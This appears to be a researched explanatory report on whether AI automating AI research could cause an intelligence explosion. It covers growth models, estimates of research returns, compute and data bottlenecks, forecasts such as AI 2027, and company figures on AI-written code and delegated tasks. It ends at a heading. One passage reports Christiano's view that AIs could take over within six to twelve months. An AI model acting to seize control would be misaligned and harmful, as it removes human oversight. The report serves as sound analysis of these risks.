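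But both versions depend on chips, the slowest of the loops, and in the simplified one the seventh doubling would have to take only eleven days. Ord adds that chipmakers have needed more and more people and money to maintain even the ordinary rate of improvement. A similar series could occur in software if each AI found ways to train its successor faster, but he expects the training time to reach some minimum there too.

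### Fast growth without an infinity

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows extremely fast growth. If every round takes three months and doubles A, then A rises 16-fold in a year and about a million-fold in five. Growth is even faster if each round adds the square of the current A. Starting from 1, A then goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round, fifteen months after the start.

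Suppose the 17-month example instead runs in rounds of exactly three months, with the same λ, β and initial pace, and that the AI works throughout each round at the pace it had when the round began. A then reaches about 5 after a year, 18 after eighteen months and 380 after twenty-seven. It passes 512 in the following round, almost a year later than in the smooth version. A no longer becomes infinite at 19 months, or at any later date, but after three years it would exceed 300,000 if the equation still held, which is doubtful. The delay therefore helps a careful developer somewhat, but not a great deal.

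Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. The fastest loop, rewriting the program around a model, can take seconds, but he expects its gains to run out quickly. AIs might substantially shorten the slower loops, which take months to decades, but each seems to include some work that can't be shortened below a certain time.

If each round also improves A by a roughly constant percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

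Phase 0: People do the research, and A grows at a steady percentage rate.

Phase 1: AIs take over more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs.

Phase 2: Rounds can't get any shorter. A grows at a steady rate again, but a much higher one.

Phase 3: A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only in Phase 1. Much of the total gain could come in Phase 2, when the percentage growth rate is no longer rising. Ord lists several things that could set the ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Some of these may be far below the limits of intelligence itself, so different intelligence explosions could end at quite different levels.

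Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same. If testing each new model took as long as it does now, ten times as much would change between one completed test and the next. A developer or government looking for danger should therefore not wait for signs that growth is heading towards infinity, or even for a growth rate that keeps rising.

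### What A measures

L = C · A holds only if doubling A doubles the amount of research the AIs can do. Very few measures of AI ability are known to have that property, and the choice of measure can change whether progress appears to speed up or slow down.

A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue that Good's intelligence explosion need not happen. Chess programs had improved along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing AIs is like playing chess, ever larger gains in intelligence would bring only steady improvements in design, and machine intelligence would grow at barely more than a constant speed.

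Whether progress in chess looks like a straight line depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. As Ord observes, Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains the same number of points every year is improving exponentially when measured by odds. Neither scale is more correct than the other, which weakens the argument from chess. But this doesn't show that AI design will go better, because neither scale measures how much research a better AI can do, which is what matters.

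Ord finds one result that survives such a change of scale. Because a quantity's logarithm grows without limit whenever the quantity does, the two either become infinite at the same date or never do. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on whether one plots the quantity or its logarithm.

Other measures can reach infinity even when little has changed. Suppose an AI goes from making a mistake once every 10 hours on average to once every 100, then once every 1,000, and finally stops making mistakes altogether. The average time between mistakes is then infinite, but the AI's chance of getting through an hour without one has risen only from about 90% to 100%. Ord thinks that the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is somewhat like this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success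 rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn anything new.

Many modellers avoid the problem by letting A measure efficiency, because running twice as many copies on the same chips has a fairly clear meaning. Ord says this makes the result a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming cleverer. Chan and colleagues show that the same equation follows if A measures gains in ability instead, provided that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

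Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, objects to treating the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AIs can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

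In his model, efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing could substitute for it, research could never run more than ten times as fast as with people alone, however many AIs there were. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because the developer would spread the same AI workforce over more tasks without making it larger. People always do some of the work in the model, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough.

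Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so capability appears to be well above 1, while efficiency could be above or below it. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the runs, which suggests that measuring efficiency better would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring capability better.

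Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development for self-improvement to speed up, so an AI's developers might see a takeoff in their own figures that outsiders could barely detect.

### What early data can show

Even if a developer had a reliable measure of A and found that its growth rate was rising, this wouldn't show where the growth would end. For example, monthly growth rates of 10%, about 11% and 12.5% fit a curve on which A becomes infinite ten months after the first reading. An equally good fit is a growth rate that rises by 1.25 percentage points every month, which would make A about five times as large by the same date. Among the three readings, the two paths differ only in the second, by a little over a tenth of a percentage point,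 and no measurement of AI progress is anywhere near that precise.

Several researchers found that the history of world population closely fitted a curve that would become infinite at a definite date. According to Sandberg, population has not followed the curve since 1970. Its growth had been speeding up for a very long time, but that did not guarantee that it would keep speeding up over the next few decades.

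There is a specific reason to expect false starts with AI. Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition for acceleration: a 1% rise in A must raise the speed of progress by more than 1%, once all the feedback has had its effect. They don't assume that this response stays the same, and they think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others. The result could be a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AIs are good at improving only one of them. If they repeatedly halve the computing power that process needs, the total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. It can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Someone who measured progress during the first few rounds might think that an explosion had begun.

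Progress could also look disappointing only because AIs still depended on people for one part of the work, and then speed up sharply once AIs could do that part too. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an infinity unless one knows the mathematical form of the growth in advance, because weak returns at one stage can be made up later. He treats a response above 1% as limited evidence for an explosion and a response below 1% as limited evidence against one.

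Ord also suggests watching how the response changes over time, and how far and how quickly developers can shorten the generation time. The generation time is easier to measure than A, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, but a company knows when it started a training run and when the resulting model began to help with the next one. Ord proposes that governments might require frontier developers to report these times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

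## What could slow it down, and how long do forecasters think it would take?

With full automation and no other constraints, progress accelerates when r is above 1. But nobody has measured r well, and AI research would still need chips for experiments, data for training, people for the tasks AIs can't do, and time for long training runs. Some of these constraints could make an acceleration fade out, while others would only limit the pace, perhaps to a level far above today's.

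### Ideas that get harder to find

Each advance uses up some of the easy gains, because developers can't make the same discovery twice. Tadepalli mentions that AI developers have already made two such gains by removing duplicated text from training data and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

To estimate r, researchers compare how much software has improved with how much the effort behind it has grown. r is 1 if efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles, and 2 if it quadruples. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They had no count of researchers, so they measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. They measured software improvement using earlier estimates of how quickly developers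 had cut the computing power needed to reach a given result.

Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

The true values could be higher. Counting papers in one field leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count that included academic research would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use.

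The value of r could also be lower, because computing power grew enormously during the same years. Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances bring big gains only at a large scale. The transformer, for example, helps a developer with a lot of computing power greatly, but brings fairly small gains to a developer with little. If growing computing power made past advances possible, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the relevant case for a software-driven explosion.

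Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, which is about its share of the spending, r comes out at 0.96. So a reasonable change of method can move r across the threshold.

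Tadepalli's simulations are just as sensitive. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an intelligence explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An r above 1 is plausible on this evidence, perhaps more likely than not, but a forecast that depends on the exact value of r can't be very reliable.

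### Chips for experiments

Suppose a company's AIs suddenly supply a thousand times as much research labour, but the company has no more chips. Each researcher, human or AI, then has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. If labour and computing power are substitutes, this does little harm, because the researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and design smaller ones. If they are complements, most of the new researchers have to wait for computing time.

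Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies raise computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Employees and computing power are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with fewer than thirty yearly observations in total.

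They did the calculation in two ways. The first treats all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. The second assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, so it counts how many experiments of nearly frontier size a company can afford. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

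Both results come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and buyers who respond to a lower price by spending a larger share on something are treating it as a substitute for what they bought before. But a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Buyers who spend a larger share on something after its price rises probably can't do without it.

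The condition for an explosion depends on which calculation is right. With substitutes, it is the usual one, r above 1. With complements, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if software improvements make new ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's spending on research computing, so they used a news report that put OpenAI's at a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments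 and only 10% to final training runs.

Better data on past spending might not settle the matter, since the answer depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. More research could improve these extrapolations, and AIs could do that research. But the most important ideas might show their value only at full scale.

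Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps, but helps less without extra chips. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, r falls to a third of its original value. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other two estimates also fall below 1. The acceleration would then fade, though the first burst of AI labour could still speed up progress for a while.

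Even if limited computing power caps the speed of software progress, the cap might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models the economists' argument with a formula in which labour and computing are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would then speed up software progress about 30 times. That rules out infinite growth, but two and a half years of progress at the present pace would take a month. A finite number of AIs would have a smaller effect. If labour and computing start with equal weight, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 24 times as fast.

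Oddly, the formula's limit is a multiple of the starting pace. If a company had all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same weights would imply that no number of geniuses could make progress more than about 30 times as fast as that one person, which is surely too low. The limit of 30 is meaningful only if companies now have roughly enough researchers to make good use of their chips.

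### Data

Developers have trained language models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

Developers have got round this in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning to train models on their own attempts. The method suits AI research well, because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. It suits biology much less, because the speed of an experiment on living cells is limited by the cells themselves.

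Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, AIs would have to keep producing better data as well as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining data gives only a one-time gain, but that AIs could help design new reinforcement learning environments, which developers are only beginning to learn how to build well. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to leave AIs superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others than to stop them improving at AI research.

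### Tasks that resist automation

The tasks left to people limit the pace of research, as in Tadepalli's model. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, July 2026) models this limit in both software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, if automation advances fast enough in both, research labour can in theory still grow to infinity in a finite time. However, there are no good data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they matter.

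Tadepalli tried to estimate the speed of automation from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. He fitted a curve to the times skilled people took on the longer of the 96 tasks in METR's test. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AIs take over about 60% of the work people still do. If people did 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4% and the next with 1.6%.

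In the data Tadepalli used, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes only 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power, so with a fixed stock of chips a doubling would take about nine months. His high estimate for capability already allows for this slower rate.

The weak point is the assumption that longer tasks are always harder. A senior researcher might take ten minutes to decide that a project isn't worth pursuing, and an AI that can write code for a week might still get that decision wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. If the work left to people is mostly judgement, their share could shrink by much less than 60% each time the time horizon doubles.

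### Work that takes time

A company must wait for a training run to finish before it can use the new model, however many researchers it has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this wait could keep getting shorter, because better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. That is true for a model of a given ability, but a developer who doubles training efficiency can train either the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time. A company with rivals may well choose the better model.

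There is also a limit to how much research can be done in parallel. The standard growth equation leaves this limit out, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't do this, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and it may well fail when effort grows a thousandfold.

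In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), the economist Philip Trammell proposes a version of the standard equation in which the effect of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is. At any moment there is a maximum pace that no number of researchers can exceed, but the maximum rises as the software improves. The early part of an explosion would then be much slower than the standard equation implies. It is hard to say how much slower, because Trammell's equation is more difficult to fit to data than the original.

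### Millions of AI researchers

These frictions have to be weighed against the size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce one at a time. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

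This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would have running costs like today's and would need about as many tokens for a day's work as the models in the test. The second assumption looks doubtful, because those models were not doing the work of top researchers, and a system that could might think for much longer. The calculation also counts chips that OpenAI needs for serving customers. Even if the result is a hundred times too high, that would still leave 200,000 researchers, many times more than any AI company employs.

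But the frictions would be very strong at this scale. If a company with 2,000 researchers added 20 million AI ones, each would have about a ten-thousandth as much computing power for experiments as a researcher has now. Chan and colleagues argue that large speed-ups are still believable, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had ten times fewer researchers or if their researchers worked ten times more slowly. That comparison is reasonable for the first tenfold increase, but it is much weaker evidence that the thousandth researcher per chip would be as useful as the first.

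### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues look for a way to tell whether AI's help is already strong enough to overcome the frictions. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Such an acceleration is necessary for a software-driven explosion but doesn't require full automation.

Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so tripling efficiency again would require tripling research effort. If past trends hold, tripling efficiency would also add about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make AIs useful enough to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

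They then compare this threshold of 15% per point with recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The true figure may be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated and research involves more than engineering.

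But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, and they believe the gain per point has been growing. The threshold also depends heavily on its inputs. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the staff's 9% would exceed it. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, as companies run more AI agents, the threshold moves back up. Two of the paper's economists wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

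### Forecasts of how long it would take

Forecasters often answer different questions. Some estimate when AIs will take over AI research, and others how fast things will go afterwards.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their estimates depend on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and r, for which they used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The acceleration soon fades at the bottom of that range but is very strong at the top, which helps explain why their forecast is so spread out.

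*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is much more definite. In it, AIs fully automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly everything, before the end of the year. The scenario describes one possible course of events. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

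Forecasts of when a takeoff would start can depend heavily on a single assumption. After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project built a new model that extrapolated METR's time horizon until AIs could do all of a company's coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the model's assumption about how much easier or harder each further doubling of the time horizon gets could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own, simpler model doesn't use the time horizon.

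The forecasters accepted much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. They assume that a company could replace all its software engineers once the speed-up reaches about 20 times. They subtract one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and estimate that the result doubles every 3.5 to 5 months or so. At those rates, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would reach 20 times in about 9 to 13 months. If the staff were too optimistic and the real speed-up was only twofold, it would take about 21 months at the slower rate.

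Other forecasts about the start rely more on judgement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. A METR pilot survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked instead about the pace of growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. The survey is now old for this field.

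### How the forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by early 2026 the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. These are fairly good results for such a bold scenario, though Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

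Their expectations for the future have changed much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed that AI would help research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR's time horizon grew faster than they had expected and a new Claude model impressed him. The dates barely changed in August.

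The forecasts moved the most in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

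They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic had been making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, even though many of the quantities the scenario predicted had been behind schedule.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slower takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

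These changes probably reflect real evidence, but much of it comes from one study of one company. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's central estimate was a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. The 80% was explicitly a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. If compute explained more of the speed-up than METR thinks, the case for a takeoff in 2027 would be much weaker.

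## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, run many of the experiments and have begun to supply some of the ideas. They lead much less of the research, about a quarter at Anthropic in August 2026 by the company's own count, and people still set the priorities. It is harder to say how much this speeds up AI progress, because most published figures measure what goes into research, such as lines of code or hours of AI work, and come from the companies themselves.

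### More code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is the most detailed account of how much AI research AI systems do. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits.

A share like this doesn't show how much human work AI has taken over. If engineers typed as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share would be 80% without it replacing any of their typing. Something like that may have happened, because the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, though other programs generate some of it automatically.

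Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR suggested some reasons in a July 2026 note. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also speed people up more than 20 times on minor code that they would never have written otherwise, and which is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

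More code also needs more checking, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is added to the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

Even a perfect measure of coding would cover only part of research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher's work overall goes about 1.8 times as fast. If writing code takes a quarter of the time, the work overall goes less than 1.3 times as fast.

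### What researchers say about their own speed

Surveys can avoid this problem by asking researchers about all of their work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

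There are good reasons for that caution. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 and thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them faster.

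AI tools are much better now, so that result is weak evidence about 2026. Repeating the trial would be useful, but METR reported in February that its newer experiments had selection problems, including in which tasks developers chose to submit. If developers leave out the tasks they most want AI for, the experiment will underestimate AI's benefit. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

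In another survey, at OpenAI, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 people without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much per person. Someone who thought agents quadrupled everyone's output should have been willing to give up 75%. Neither survey is precise, but the gap between their results suggests that the wording of the question matters a good deal.

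### Running experiments and choosing the next one

Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results of the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

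This is strong evidence that AI has become far better at one kind of research task. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models.

Anthropic also tested a separate skill, choosing what to try next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

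The test favoured the models, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows some improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A company could still benefit from a second opinion that is good at spotting detours.

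Sceptics think the most important work left to humans is judgement. They argue that if people still have to decide which problems are worth solving, an AI that does everything else is only a very capable assistant. Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair description of much AI research, but someone still has to decide what to make bigger. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

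### Handing over whole tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development Claude leads. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights each task by human working time, so longer tasks count for more, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work.

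The 26% share of work is compatible with the 80% share of code because Claude can write nearly all the code in a project that a person leads. If Claude saved people all the time they would have spent on that 26%, and helped with nothing else, the same staff would get through only about 1.35 times as much work. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI's help with the other 74%, or from work that nobody would have done without AI.

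OpenAI's figures also measure delegation, but in different ways. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

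The same account reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents started. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much as one that finds something. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot, although running its own models costs it less than the list price.

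Success rates are more useful than running time. OpenAI estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. So the "intern" can do some tasks that last days, but in October it still failed or needed help on most tasks that last a working day.

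Raising an agent's success rate from 23% to 46% can make a large practical difference. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends an hour on instructions and checking, and does the task personally if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes about 3.3 hours of the researcher's time on average, which is longer than doing it without the agent. At 46%, it takes about 2.6 hours. The break-even rate is 33%. Real researchers can do better, because a failed attempt may still be partly usable and because they can run several agents at once. More than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI had at least four running at their daily peak.

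OpenAI accepts that some of the improvement may come from people instead of models. The mix of tasks changed over those months, and researchers who learn which jobs agents are good at will see fewer failures even if the agents stay the same. Agents also needed a lot of steering earlier in the year. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

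OpenAI also recorded a sign of progress that is not easily explained by enthusiasm. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. Agents had apparently taken over much of the troubleshooting. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. That fraction may understate how much planning they did, since a decision like "stop this project" takes only a few words, but it is consistent with what the researchers say.

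In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking work of poor quality. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report sampled, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

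### How long a task can an AI do?

The companies' figures depend on which tasks their staff choose to give to AI. METR tests every model on the same fixed set of tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to whether the models themselves have improved.

The horizon has grown from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says it now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update of the test, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

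These figures don't show that AI is speeding up its own development. The forum post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. While this training was a small part of a company's computing budget, the company could multiply it without adding much to the total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget, so the post predicts that the horizon's growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's three examples are also consistent with a slowdown, since the horizon grew more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second, but three models are far too few to confirm one.

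The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The measure is therefore becoming less precise for newer models, where it matters more.

A long time horizon need not mean an equally large gain at work. In a talk for AI Engineer, METR researcher Joel Becker compared the time-horizon study with METR's trial of programmers and noted that their results can be surprisingly different. Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A programmer who has worked on a project for years knows many things about it that no test includes, and may reject code that passes every automatic check.

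### From activity to progress

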